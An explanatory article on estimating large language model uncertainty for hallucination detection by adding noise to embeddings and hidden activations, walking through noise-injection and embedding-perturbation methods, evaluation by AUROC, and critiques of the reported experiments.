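# Estimating a language model's uncertainty by adding noise to its embeddings and hidden states

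## What is noise injection, and why use it instead of sampling tokens?

Noise injection is a way of estimating how uncertain a large language model is about an answer. A researcher adds small random numbers to the vectors that the model computes as it processes a question, repeats this several times with new random numbers, and measures how much the output changes. The more the output varies between runs, the higher the uncertainty score. Its usual purpose is to detect hallucinations, meaning fluent but false answers, though most experiments count any incorrect answer as a hallucination.

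Noise injection needs no further training and no second model, but it does need access to the model's internals. Most of the experiments therefore use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The main alternative, sampling tokens, is simpler. It means asking the model the same question several times and letting its usual random choice of words vary the answers. Noise injection adds randomness to the embeddings and hidden states instead.

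### From a question to an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species* as an example. Software first splits the question's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of learned numbers stored as a row in a table. The model receives this vector as input to represent the token.

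The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more in a transformer, the standard design for language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). Each layer has two main parts. The attention block computes a weighted sum of information from the current and earlier positions, so the vector at the end of the question can carry information about which book the question names. The MLP block then processes each position separately, using two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them. Each block adds its output to a running sum at that position, called the residual stream. The vector at a position after a given layer is a hidden state. "Activation" is the wider term for any vector computed inside a layer, such as a block's output.

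A random vector added to the running sum halfway through the layers stays in the sum and feeds into every later layer, and attention can carry its effects to later positions.

At the top of the stack the model turns the last position's hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits *u* into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T)

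T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the probability of the most likely word rises to 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

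The last step is to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model then adds the chosen token (ideally "Charles") to the text and repeats the whole computation to get the next one ("Darwin").

### Where randomness can enter

In ordinary use the only deliberate randomness is in that last step. Researchers who study uncertainty have added it in four other places.

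| Place | What varies from run to run |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | The wording, or the order of the worked examples in it |
| Embeddings | A small random vector added to each token's embedding |
| Activations | A small random vector added to the output of a block in chosen layers |
| Weights | The model's learned parameters, each shifted slightly |
| Token choice | The draw from the next-token probabilities |

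*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes generation in two stages. The input and the parameters together produce a sequence of probability distributions over tokens, and a decoding rule then turns those distributions into text. Randomness in the input or the parameters changes the distributions, while randomness in the decoding rule only changes which tokens are chosen from them.

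Given the same preceding text, token sampling draws from the same distribution on every run. Suppose a model gives the first word of its answer a probability of 0.95 on each of two questions. With a little noise added inside the model, that probability might stay between 0.94 and 0.96 for one question but swing between 0.4 and 0.99 for the other. Sampling the word without noise would not reveal this difference, even after a thousand draws, because its probability is the same for both questions. Whether the second answer is more likely to be false is an empirical question.

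### Scoring agreement

Both approaches commonly produce a consistency score by running the model several times on one question and measuring how much the answers agree. The assumption is that a model repeats an answer more often when it has learned it well than when it is guessing. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) formalised this assumption in three ways and found support for it on eight datasets, covering question answering, summarisation and the translation of questions into database queries. Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, and the two with the best overall record both measure agreement among sampled answers.

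A model already outputs probabilities, but running it ten times can still be worthwhile because those probabilities belong to strings of tokens, not to meanings. "Darwin", "Charles Darwin" and "It was Darwin" split the probability of a single answer, and long answers get lower probabilities than short ones simply because they are long. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives both objections. One remedy it describes is the semantic entropy of Kuhn and colleagues, which groups sampled answers that imply each other and measures the spread over the groups.

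A simpler score does for questions with short final answers. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, call it answer entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of runs that ended in the answer *a*, and the sum runs over the distinct answers. Liu and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The task is to find the total number of bolts in a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre. Two of the model's three responses add 2 and 1 to get 3, and the third multiplies 2 by 2 to get 4, so the shares are 2/3 and 1/3. Liu and colleagues report an entropy of 0.275, which uses base-10 logarithms; in natural logarithms it is about 0.64. The choice of base doesn't affect how questions rank. Three identical answers would have scored 0, and three different ones about 1.10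 in natural logarithms. The score depends only on the final answers, so two responses that reach 3 by different reasoning still count as agreeing.

In principle, greedy decoding yields the same text every time for the same prompt, so the entropy is 0 for every question, whether the answer is right or wrong. In practice, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services vary their answers even at temperature 0. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the main cause is that servers process several users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the total depend on that order. This variation is a kind of noise, but its size depends on how busy the server is and isn't chosen to suit the measurement.

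Researchers test an uncertainty score on questions with known answers, checking whether the model's wrong answers score higher than its right ones. The standard measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gets two questions wrong, with scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three right, with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one, and the wrong answer scores higher in all of them except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Greedy decoding gives every answer a score of zero, so every pair would be a tie and the AUROC would be exactly 50%, the same as guessing.

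AUROC measures only how well the score ranks wrong answers above correct ones, so an AUROC of 83% does not mean that an answer with a high score has an 83% chance of being wrong. Anyone who wants to use the score to reject answers still has to pick a threshold.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's answers can vary even when none of them is wrong. A model asked ten times to name a fruit may well name seven different ones, which gives high answer entropy even though every answer is correct. If it instead gave seven different birth years for an obscure chemist in ten tries, the entropy could be just as high, but most of the ten answers would be wrong.

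The fruit question is a case of aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data or the question and would remain even with unlimited training data. Ou and colleagues give the example of storytelling, where one prompt has many equally good continuations. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited training data and would shrink with more of it. Ou and colleagues' examples are niche technical questions and events after the model's training. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that a model's token probabilities cannot by themselves separate the two, because a flat distribution may reflect many good answers or no knowledge of the right one.

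Liu and colleagues argue for adding noise because, they say, sampling tokens from one fixed model mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, one would want to compare many models that could plausibly have come from training on the same data and see where they disagree. Retraining a large language model dozens of times is impractical, so they add noise to one model's activations and treat each noisy version as a substitute for another plausible model. Whether these versions are adequate substitutes for separately trained models is open to dispute.

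Their second argument does not depend on the labels. The aim here is to find out whether an answer stays the same when the model's computation is disturbed, whereas people usually sample to get a variety of answers. For this purpose, there is no special reason to disturb only the final choice of token. The method that Liu and colleagues recommend adds noise on top of token sampling, and they report better detection from the combination than from token sampling alone.

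### From dropout to added noise

The idea of running a network several times with random changes inside it is older than today's language models and goes back to dropout. This training technique sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step to keep the network from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on and passed the same input through the network many times. They took the average output as the prediction and the spread as a measure of the model's uncertainty. They argued mathematically that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference, which keeps a distribution over possible weights instead of a single setting. Each pass with dropout on is then a draw from that distribution.

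Gal and Ghahramani also warned against reading a high softmax output as confidence, since a classifier can assign a class a probability of 1 even when the input is far from anything in its training data. They showed a similar failure in a network trained to predict carbon dioxide levels at Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the end of the data, the ordinary network predicted a senseless value with no indication of uncertainty. With dropout left on, the predictions were still senseless, but they varied widely between runs.

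That justification covers only networks trained with dropout. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested methods without this requirement. They added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.5, to a single layer of already trained image networks at inference, and used the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. They also applied dropout to networks trained without it. For sharpening low-resolution images and estimating depth from a single photograph, these methods worked about as well as established ones that require training, and sometimes better. The theorem they offered as an explanation holds only when the noise is mild enough to keep the average prediction close to the truth.

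Many language models, including the Llama family, have no dropout layers, which is largely why researchers moved from dropout to noise injection for these models. Liu and colleagues tried adding dropout anyway, zeroing 1% of the MLP outputs in the upper layers, and accuracy on a commonsense quiz fell from 70.1% to 67.5%. With added noise instead, accuracy was 70.8%. They suspect that zeroing a unit can destroy information the model needs, whereas adding a little noise only blurs it.

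### New answers, or the old answer rescored

Researchers use noise on language models in two ways, and the resulting scores are not interchangeable.

One way to use noise is to regenerate the answer. Liu and colleagues draw a random vector, add it to the MLP outputs of chosen layers at every token, and let the model write a complete answer. They do this with ten different vectors and compute the answer entropy, which gives one number for the whole question. Small disturbances can grow during generation, because a single changed token near the start may change the rest of the answer.

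The other is to rescore. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, start from an answer that the model has already written and never change a word of it. They add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the question and the answer together, then recompute the probability of each token in the answer. Over several repeats, the score for the token x(t) is the variance of its log-probability:

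Pert(x(t)) = Var[ log Pr( x(t) | noisy embeddings of all earlier tokens ) ]

This gives a number for every token, so it can be used to find the doubtful step in a long solution. It also takes less compute than regeneration, which has to produce each new answer token by token. Here the text already exists, and one pass through the model gives the probabilities at all positions.

Regenerating an answer under noise and rescoring the original answer can give different uncertainty estimates. Suppose that noise lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. Greedy decoding still picks that token, so the regenerated answer is the same and the entropy stays at 0, but the token's log-probability falls by about 0.4, which is a large change for a rescoring method. If two tokens are nearly tied, at 0.50 and 0.49, a shift of 0.01 can change the greedy choice and therefore the answer, while the log-probability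 of the original token hardly changes.

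## How does noise in the hidden activations produce different answers?

Under greedy decoding, noise changes an answer only if it changes the most probable token at some step. Liu and colleagues produce this effect without altering the model's weights.

### The procedure

The user picks a noise scale α and a set of layers, roughly the top third of the stack. The rest goes as follows.

1. Draw a vector ε of random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and α. The vector is as long as a hidden state, which means 4,096 numbers for Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters.
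2. Let the model read the question and write a complete answer. At every token, in each of the chosen layers, add ε to the output of the MLP block.
3. Discard ε, draw a new one and answer the question again, until there are K = 10 answers.
4. Extract the final answer from each response and compute the answer entropy.

If h is the residual stream at one position, the MLP step in a chosen layer becomes

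h ← h + MLP(h) + ε

Noise can change which token is chosen when the top logits are close. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, which are the logits of two competing tokens, A and B. Without noise the logits are 2.0 for A and 1.9 for B, so greedy decoding always picks A. Now suppose three layers each add the same noise draw ε, with α = 0.07. If ε = (0.01, 0.06), the layers add (0.03, 0.18) in total, the logits become 2.03 and 2.08, and greedy decoding picks B. If ε = (0.05, 0.02), the logits become 2.15 and 1.96, and it still picks A. Over many draws it picks B about 14% of the time, so one or two answers in ten would differ from the rest.

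Now suppose B's logit starts at 1.0 instead. The noise can close the gap by at most 3 × 0.07 = 0.21, so the model picks A on every run and the entropy is 0. By contrast, token sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would still pick B about 12% of the time, compared with 45% in the first case.

In a real model, whether noise changes the answer depends on more than the gap between the top tokens. Noise added at one layer passes through all the layers above it, which may amplify it for one question and damp it for another.

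### One random vector for a whole answer

Liu and colleagues could have drawn new noise at every token. Their reason for keeping ε fixed is clearest from the formula in the slides that Liu and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026:

p(y | x) = ∫ Π p(y(t) | y(<t), x, ω) q(ω) dω

Here x is the question, y(t) is the answer's t-th token, and y(<t) is the text before it. ω is a setting of the model's parameters, and q(ω) is the distribution over settings that the noise creates. The product over tokens is inside the integral, so each answer comes entirely from one setting, which amounts to one slightly altered model. If the noise were redrawn at every token, a different altered model would generate each token.

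Adding noise to the activations can be described as changing the model's parameters. The MLP block ends with a matrix multiplication, after which many networks add a learned constant vector, the bias. Llama models leave out the bias, which is the same as having a bias of zero, so adding ε here is the same as changing the bias from zero to ε. This equivalence holds only because ε stays fixed for the whole answer. The change is very limited, since it adds only 4,096 random numbers, repeated in each chosen layer, and leaves the model's billions of weights unchanged.

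Using the same noise vector in every chosen layer pushes the residual stream in the same direction each time. If each layer drew its own noise, high values from one layer would often offset low values from the next, cancelling much of the variation.

The model can also generate the ten answers in parallel, as rows of one batch. All the rows pass through the same weight matrices, but ε is added after the multiplication, so each row can have its own noise vector. Ten vectors for Llama-2-7B-chat take up about 80 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Randomly changing the weight matrices instead would be much less convenient, because the ten answers would need either ten versions of those matrices or ten runs one after another.

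### Noise without token sampling, and with it

Liu and colleagues first tested noise as the only source of randomness. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat the GSM8K school mathematics problems, used greedy decoding so that the choice of token was deterministic, and drew the noise from between 0 and 0.07. Answers to the same problem varied, and their entropy tended to be higher on problems that the model got wrong.

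They then compared these entropies with those from ordinary token sampling on the same problems. The correlation was 0.58, so each score accounts for about a third of the variance in the other (0.58² ≈ 0.34). Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of randomness complement each other.

The correlation of 0.58 probably overstates how different the two are. Each entropy is a rough estimate from only ten answers, so even two separate batches of ten token samples would not correlate perfectly. The 0.58 should therefore be compared with the correlation between such batches. If that were 0.8, for example, 0.58 would be much weaker evidence of a separate signal than it seems when compared with 1.

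The recommended method gets randomness from both token sampling and noise in the hidden activations. At a temperature of 0.5, token sampling alone gave an AUROC of 71.56% on GSM8K, and adding noise raised it to 76.14%.

Both of those figures include token sampling, so they do not show how well noise works alone. Both also use a fixed temperature of 0.5, which is fairly low, and a model sampled that way may give the same wrong answer ten times. Anything that makes its answers vary on some of those questions, but not on the ones it gets right, will raise the AUROC. Noise does this, but a higher temperature might too, so the comparison at 0.5 doesn't show whether the benefit is specific to noise or would come from any added variety.

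### Results on six models

Liu and colleagues ran the comparison on six models and three sets of questions: GSM8K, CSQA (multiple-choice common-sense questions), and TriviaQA (trivia questions). The table shows the AUROC without and with noise for the five models in their conference slides.

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B-it | 51.36 → 57.11 | 58.97 → 61.71 | 68.65 → 69.38 |
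| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 65.86 → 72.51 | 75.05 → 76.60 | 82.00 → 82.02 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.06 → 81.26 | 72.96 → 75.01 | 77.59 → 79.42 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 71.56 → 76.14 | 70.59 → 71.56 | 74.03 → 75.05 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 77.20 → 79.25 | 67.55 → 69.10 | 73.39 → 75.10 |

Noise helps in all fifteen cases, though often not by much. The average gain over these five models is 4.4 points on GSM8K, 1.8 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. The reported margins of error overlap in two cases, Phi-3-mini on TriviaQA (a gain of only 0.02) and Llama-2-13B-chat on CSQA (a gain of 1.55, with a margin of about 1 point on each figure). On GSM8K, the gains are largest for the models where token sampling did worst. Gemma-2B-it was barely better than guessing before noise was added and was still a weak detector afterwards.

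All five models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also used different noise scales for different models. On CSQA, for example, they used 0.03 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 0.05 for Llama-2-13B-chat.

One plausible reason noise helps more with mathematics than with trivia is that mathematics answers are longer. A solution to a GSM8K problem takes several steps, and a changed token in any of them can alter the final number. A trivia answer is a name or a date, so there are few places where noise can have an effect.

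A related method suggests another possible reason. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, switch off parts of the attention block instead of adding noise. An attention block consists of many heads, which gather information from earlier positions in parallel. The method keeps the model's greedy answer and rescores it 40 times, each time silencing every head in one layer with a probability of 15%. The score for a token measures how far the 40 probability distributions disagree:

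MI = H(average distribution) − average of H(each distribution)

H is the entropy. If all 40 distributions are equally flat, the two terms are equal and the score is 0. If each distribution is concentrated on one token but that token varies between distributions, the score is high. The full method also gives less weight to disagreement between tokens with similar meanings, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

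Kim and colleagues predicted that their method would work when the answer is in a passage the model has just read, and fail when the model has to recall a fact from training. Their results roughly matched this prediction. They measured how much discarding the most uncertain answers improves the quality of the rest, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. With Qwen3-4B on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages, their method scored 0.52, compared with 0.45 for the simple baseline of using the probability of the whole answer. On TriviaQA without passages, their method scored 0.66 and the baseline 0.72. The pattern was the same for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, at 0.71 against 0.77, while for Mistral-7B the two tied at 0.78.

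Kim and colleagues explain this by where the information comes from. Attention heads carry information from the passage to the answer, while much of the recalled knowledge is in the MLP blocks. This doesn't easily explain Liu and colleagues' small gains on TriviaQA, because they add noise to the outputs of the MLP blocks, which should disturb recalled facts. However, ε is the same vector whatever the block has retrieved, and it is added only in the upper layers, by which point the model may already have looked up the fact. Answer length alone could also account for the small gains, since the median TriviaQA answer in Kim and colleagues' data is four tokens long.

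### Other scores and other numbers of answers

Liu and colleagues report that noise also improves detection across five uncertainty scores other than answer entropy. Existing scores compare answers by their token probabilities, their wording, their meaning, or the vectors that the model computes for them. Some of these scores work on long answers, where counting identical final answers would be useless because no two answers would match exactly.

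With any score of this kind, more answers give finer distinctions and a steadier estimate, but each one requires another full generation. One answer always has an entropy of 0, and two answers allow only two possible scores because they either agree or disagree. Ten answers can form 42 combinations of group sizes, from complete agreement to ten different results, so the score can take at most 42 values and many questions tie. Noise still helped when Liu and colleagues varied the number of answers.

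### Which answer counts as wrong?

Computing an AUROC requires labeling each question right or wrong, but its ten answers may be a mix of both. Liu and colleagues use a majority vote, counting the question as right if the most common of the ten answers is correct.

The noise affects this vote as well as the entropy. According to the slides, noise also improves accuracy, so it must change some answers from wrong to right. The two AUROC figures in each comparison are therefore based on slightly different sets of wrong answers.

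This can change the result even if no score changes. In the earlier example, the wrong answers scored 0.9 and 0.5, the right ones scored 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the AUROC was 83%. If the question with the score of 0.5 now counts as right, the only wrong answer left has the highest score, and the AUROC rises to 100%. If the question with the score of 0.9 changes instead, the AUROC falls to 50%. With thousands of questions, a few changed labels have a much smaller effect, which could go in either direction, but it still matters when the gains are only 1 or 2 points.

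Labeling the majority answer as right or wrong suits a system that shows its user that answer. If the system shows the ordinary greedy answer and uses the noisy runs only to check it, the label should be for the greedy answer. Scoring both conditions against the greedy answer's label would also show how much of the gain comes from better ranking alone.

### Where to add the noise

Liu and colleagues found that where they added the noise made little difference. They tried different ranges of layers, and tried the attention block instead of the MLP block.

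The paper probably names the wrong model for its layer experiment. It labels the experiment as Llama-2-7B-chat on CSQA, but the AUROC of 67.55% without noise, the AUROC of 69.10% with noise in the upper layers, and the α of 0.05 all match the main results for Llama-2-13B-chat. The main results for the 7B model are 70.59% and 71.56%, at α = 0.03. This matters for replicating the setup because the 7B model has 32 layers and the 13B model has 40, so the same layer number is at a different relative depth in each.

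There is another discrepancy in the comparison of attention and MLP blocks, which gives 69.95% for noise in the upper MLP blocks, while the layer experiment gives 69.10% for what looks like the same setting. This gap of 0.85 points is in line with the margin of about 1 point in the main results. Differences of this size between layers or types of block are therefore very weak evidence about where noise works best.

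Comparing layers at the same α is unfair because noise that enters near the bottom passes through more layers and has more chances to grow. The residual stream also tends to get larger as more blocks add to it, so the same α is a smaller relative disturbance near the top. A fair comparison would use the best α for each layer.

There is some evidence that the effect of noise can depend on whether it is added in the attention or MLP layers. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses dropout to make a model artificially uncertain, trains a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors) to recognise that state, and then tests whether the probe also recognises real uncertainty. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a probe that judged the question before the model answered had an AUROC of 59.2% with dropout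 in the attention layers and 44.9% with dropout in the MLP layers, compared with 55.0% without dropout. The paper's explanation is that a disturbance closer to the input passes through more of the model's normal processing and so looks more like real uncertainty.

That result is about training a probe, which has to learn to recognize uncertainty inside the model. It doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who measure disagreement between answers directly. Answer entropy can indicate uncertainty as long as the noise changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

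Adding noise only in the upper layers has one practical advantage: the model can process the question through the lower layers once and reuse the result for all ten answers. Kim and colleagues save more computation because their answer is fixed in advance. They run the question and answer together through the lower layers once and repeat only the upper layers 40 times. When the model writes new answers under noise, it can reuse only the lower-layer results for the question, since the answers soon differ.

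### Why the noise is always positive

Random noise is usually centred on zero, but Liu and colleagues draw each coordinate of ε uniformly from between 0 and α. The noise therefore has a constant part, its mean of α/2, and a random part with a standard deviation of α/√12. With α = 0.07, it adds 0.035 on average to every coordinate, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

The constant part of the noise is larger than the varying part. The average square of a number drawn from this range is α²/3, of which α²/4 comes from the mean and α²/12 from the variation. Three quarters of the squared length of a typical ε is therefore the same on every run. This constant part can change the model's answer, but it pushes all ten answers in the same direction, so it doesn't directly create disagreement between them. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about their masks, which shrink the block's output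 on every run by silencing heads. This shared change doesn't itself cause disagreement.

In some transformers, the constant part would largely disappear. Many older models subtract the average of a vector's coordinates before each block, which cancels any number added equally to all of them. Llama models rescale the vector without subtracting the average, so the constant part remains.

Liu and colleagues tested zero-mean noise in their ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time. Noise drawn from −α/2 to α/2 would vary exactly as much as noise from their usual range but have no constant push, so any difference in the results would have to come from the push.

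They justify the positive range by the SiLU function, the nonlinear step inside the MLP block. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to near zero, and its output never falls below about −0.28, so positive noise keeps its outputs close to their usual range. But this reasoning applies to noise added right after SiLU, inside the block. The block's final matrix then mixes those values using positive and negative weights, so the block's output can have either sign and has no such lower limit.

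The paper's other details suggest that the noise is added to the MLP output. One of its tables labels the location that way, and the algorithm gives ε the model's hidden dimension, which is 4,096 for Llama-2-7B-chat, while the vector inside the block has 11,008 numbers. The location affects the noise's effect as well as the justification, because noise added inside the block would pass through the final matrix, which would turn the constant push into a different vector in each layer. Someone reproducing the method would have to check the code or test both locations.

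### Noise compared with dropout

Added noise changes every coordinate by at most α, whereas dropout sets a coordinate to zero, however large its value. That may be part of why even 1% dropout reduced accuracy somewhat in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, measured how dropout affects accuracy in 19 small transformers, the largest with about 355 million parameters. They trained each model to judge whether an answer or a continuation was correct, then ran it 100 times on 200 test items with dropout at 10%, a typical rate for training. Dropout lowered accuracy in 10 of the 19 models. In the worst case, a version of RoBERTa specialised for question answering, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is no better than chance on this test.

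Their abstract describes the loss as severe in all ten models, which overstates it. The fifth-largest loss was 4.4 points, so the remaining five models lost no more than that, or about nine questions out of 200. Caiado and Hahsler also report that a much higher dropout rate cut accuracy by 27 points on factual items but by only 1 point on commonsense reasoning. This is weak evidence that reasoning is more robust, because guessing gives 50% on these items and four of the five best models scored between 46% and 54% on the reasoning items at the ordinary rate. Their accuracy had almost no room to fall.

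*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that language models can tell whether dropout or Gaussian noise is affecting their activations. Evidence about one may therefore not apply to the other.

### Does sharing the noise between layers help?

Liu and colleagues add the same noise vector to all the chosen layers, and they tested this choice against adding independent noise to each layer. Shared noise gave an AUROC of 82.70%, and independent noise gave 80.20%. They attribute the difference to independent noise cancelling out between layers.

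At the same α, however, using one shared noise vector for all the layers adds more noise directly to the residual stream than using independent vectors. If n layers add noise, the standard deviation of their total across runs is n × α/√12 in each coordinate with a shared vector, and √n × α/√12 with independent vectors. The shared version's is √n times as large, or about 3.3 times for 11 layers. This calculation ignores how later blocks process the noise.

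The constant push adds up to n × α/2 in both versions, which makes the contrast between them sharper. A quarter of the total squared disturbance varies between runs with shared noise, but only about 3% (1 part in 1 + 3n) does with independent noise in 11 layers. The rest is the same in every run, so using independent noise at this α is close to running one altered model ten times.

So the 2.5-point advantage may only mean that independent noise was too weak. It is weak because of cancellation, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but a larger α could make up for that. Raising α for the independent version would also enlarge the constant push, so a cleaner test would use zero-mean noise and multiply that version's α by √n. Both versions would then add the same amount of variation. If shared noise still did better, the advantage would have to come from pushing every layer in the same direction.

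## What does noise in the input embeddings reveal about a written answer?

Wen and colleagues designed their rescoring method to find the line a reader should check in a long solution, since a single uncertainty score for the whole solution can't locate it. They released the method in February 2026 and have revised it since.

The method runs 20 passes, each time adding noise with standard deviation σ = 0.001 to every number in every embedding. Each token's score is the variance of its 20 log-probabilities. Each pass can cover the whole answer because a token's probability depends only on the embeddings before it, so noise on later tokens can't affect it.

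### A football example

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with a problem from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The problem gives the starting positions of some football players, lists the swaps they make in order, and asks where Claire ends up. Llama-3.1-8B correctly writes that Alice is right midfielder, that Claire is goalkeeper, and that the two trade positions. It then writes that Claire is now left midfielder, when she should be right midfielder. The final sentence of its answer, which begins with "At the end of the match", repeats the mistake.

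Here is how one draw of noise changes the probabilities at the two places.

| Token | Without noise | With noise | Change in log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "At" (written) | 0.252 | 0.248 | −0.016 |
| "left" (written, wrong) | 0.773 | 0.696 | −0.105 |
| "right" (correct alternative to "left") | 0.222 | 0.295 | +0.284 |

The model gives "At" a much lower probability than "left" because it could have worded the answer in other ways. Its main alternatives to "At" are "After" and "Now", and all three lead to a sentence that puts Claire at left midfielder. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which allows for such variation by grouping answers by meaning. Adding noise to the embeddings works without this grouping here, because it barely changes the probability of "At". It does lower the probability of "left", and most of the lost probability goes to the correct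 word.

The separation is sometimes less clean. In another problem, about sorting books by colour, Llama wrote that the yellow book is "to the left" of the gray one instead of to the right. Random noise gave a high score to the harmless word "to", probably because the sentence can be phrased in several ways.

Wen and colleagues also let the model continue writing from the noisy embeddings, to check that the noise hadn't broken its reasoning. The continuations stayed coherent and on task, even when they began from "left".

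### The score as a gradient

For noise this small, the score has a simple approximate formula. Let f be the log-probability of one token, as a function of all the embedding numbers before it, and let g be its gradient, which lists how fast f changes with each of those numbers. Adding a small noise vector ε gives

f(H + ε) ≈ f(H) + g · ε

where H stands for the original embeddings. The components of ε are independent and each has variance σ², so the variance of g · ε is σ² times the sum of the squared components of g:

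Pert(x(t)) ≈ σ²‖g‖²

Here ‖g‖ is the length, or norm, of the gradient. Since g · ε is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers, it is Gaussian too, and the chance that noise lowers the log-probability by at least c is

Pr(fall ≥ c) ≈ Φ(−c / (σ‖g‖))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the gradient norm is 50. With σ = 0.001 the log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a fall of 0.1 is two standard deviations and has a probability of Φ(−2), about 2.3%. A fall of 0.1 would take a probability of 0.773 down to about 0.70, which is roughly what happened to "left". With a gradient norm of 10, the same fall would be ten standard deviations and would practically never occur.

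A high score means that small changes to the embeddings change the written token's probability a lot, in either direction. Wen and colleagues interpret the formula as the chance of finding a nearby input that gives the token a lower probability. This is correct, but a nearby input that gives it a higher probability is just as likely, because the normal distribution is symmetric.

In this range, random noise estimates the norm of a gradient. Backpropagation can compute the gradient exactly by working backwards through the network, but it would need a separate pass for each token's norm. Twenty noisy forward passes estimate the norms for all the tokens together. The estimates are rough, because a variance computed from 20 draws has a standard error of about 32%. That is good enough to tell a norm of 50 from a norm of 10, where the variances differ by a factor of 25, but not from a norm of 45.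 The formula also implies that σ shouldn't affect the ranking of tokens as long as the approximation holds, because changing σ multiplies every score by the same factor.

The score is not independent of the token's probability p. If d is the token's log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), then

‖gradient of log p‖ = (1 − p) × ‖gradient of d‖

The factor 1 − p is 0.227 for "left", which has a probability of 0.773, and 0.001 for a token with a probability of 0.999. The more probable token would need log-odds 227 times as sensitive to get the same score, so a mistake that the model writes with near certainty will usually score low. "At" has a large 1 − p, so its low score comes from its stable log-odds, which fell by about 0.02 in the example, compared with 0.40 for "left".

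### Noise aimed at the answer

The second method replaces random noise with one deliberately chosen change. It borrows from research on adversarial attacks, in which tiny, calculated changes to an input make a model fail. Wen and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, compute the gradient of this total F, and shift every embedding number by α = 0.0001 in the direction that lowers the total:

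Ĥ = H − α · sgn(∇F)

The function sgn keeps only the sign of each component, so every component moves by the same amount. A token's score is how far its log-probability falls.

A small example shows how this differs from the random version. Suppose there are only two embedding numbers, and the gradients for three tokens in the answer are (3, −1), (1, −4) and (2, 2). The gradients add up to (6, −3), so the method lowers the first number by α and raises the second by α. The log-probabilities of the three tokens fall by 4α, 5α and 0. The random scores would be proportional to the squared norms of the gradients, which are 10, 17 and 8. The third token is nearly as sensitive to random noise as the first, but its adversarial score is zero because the effects of the two shifts cancel out.

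To first order, the token scores add up to the fall in the log-probability of the whole answer (9α in the toy case), so the adversarial method divides that fall among the tokens. A token scores high when the shift that makes the whole answer less likely also makes that token much less likely, and it scores below zero if the shift makes it more likely. Wen and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the token's instability is tied to the overall reasoning. However, a token with a very large gradient also helps set the direction of the shift, so some of its alignment with the whole answer is automatic.

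The shift is a tenth of the size of the random noise in each number, but it can change a token's log-probability more because random noise mostly points in directions that hardly affect any given token. An embedding in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. Random noise in one embedding typically changes a token's log-probability by 0.001 times the norm of that log-probability's gradient with respect to the embedding. Shifting each number by 0.0001 in the direction given by the sign of its gradient component would change the log-probability by about 0.005 times the norm, if the components roughly follow a bell curve. The real shift follows the gradient for the whole answer, so it usually affects any one token less than this.

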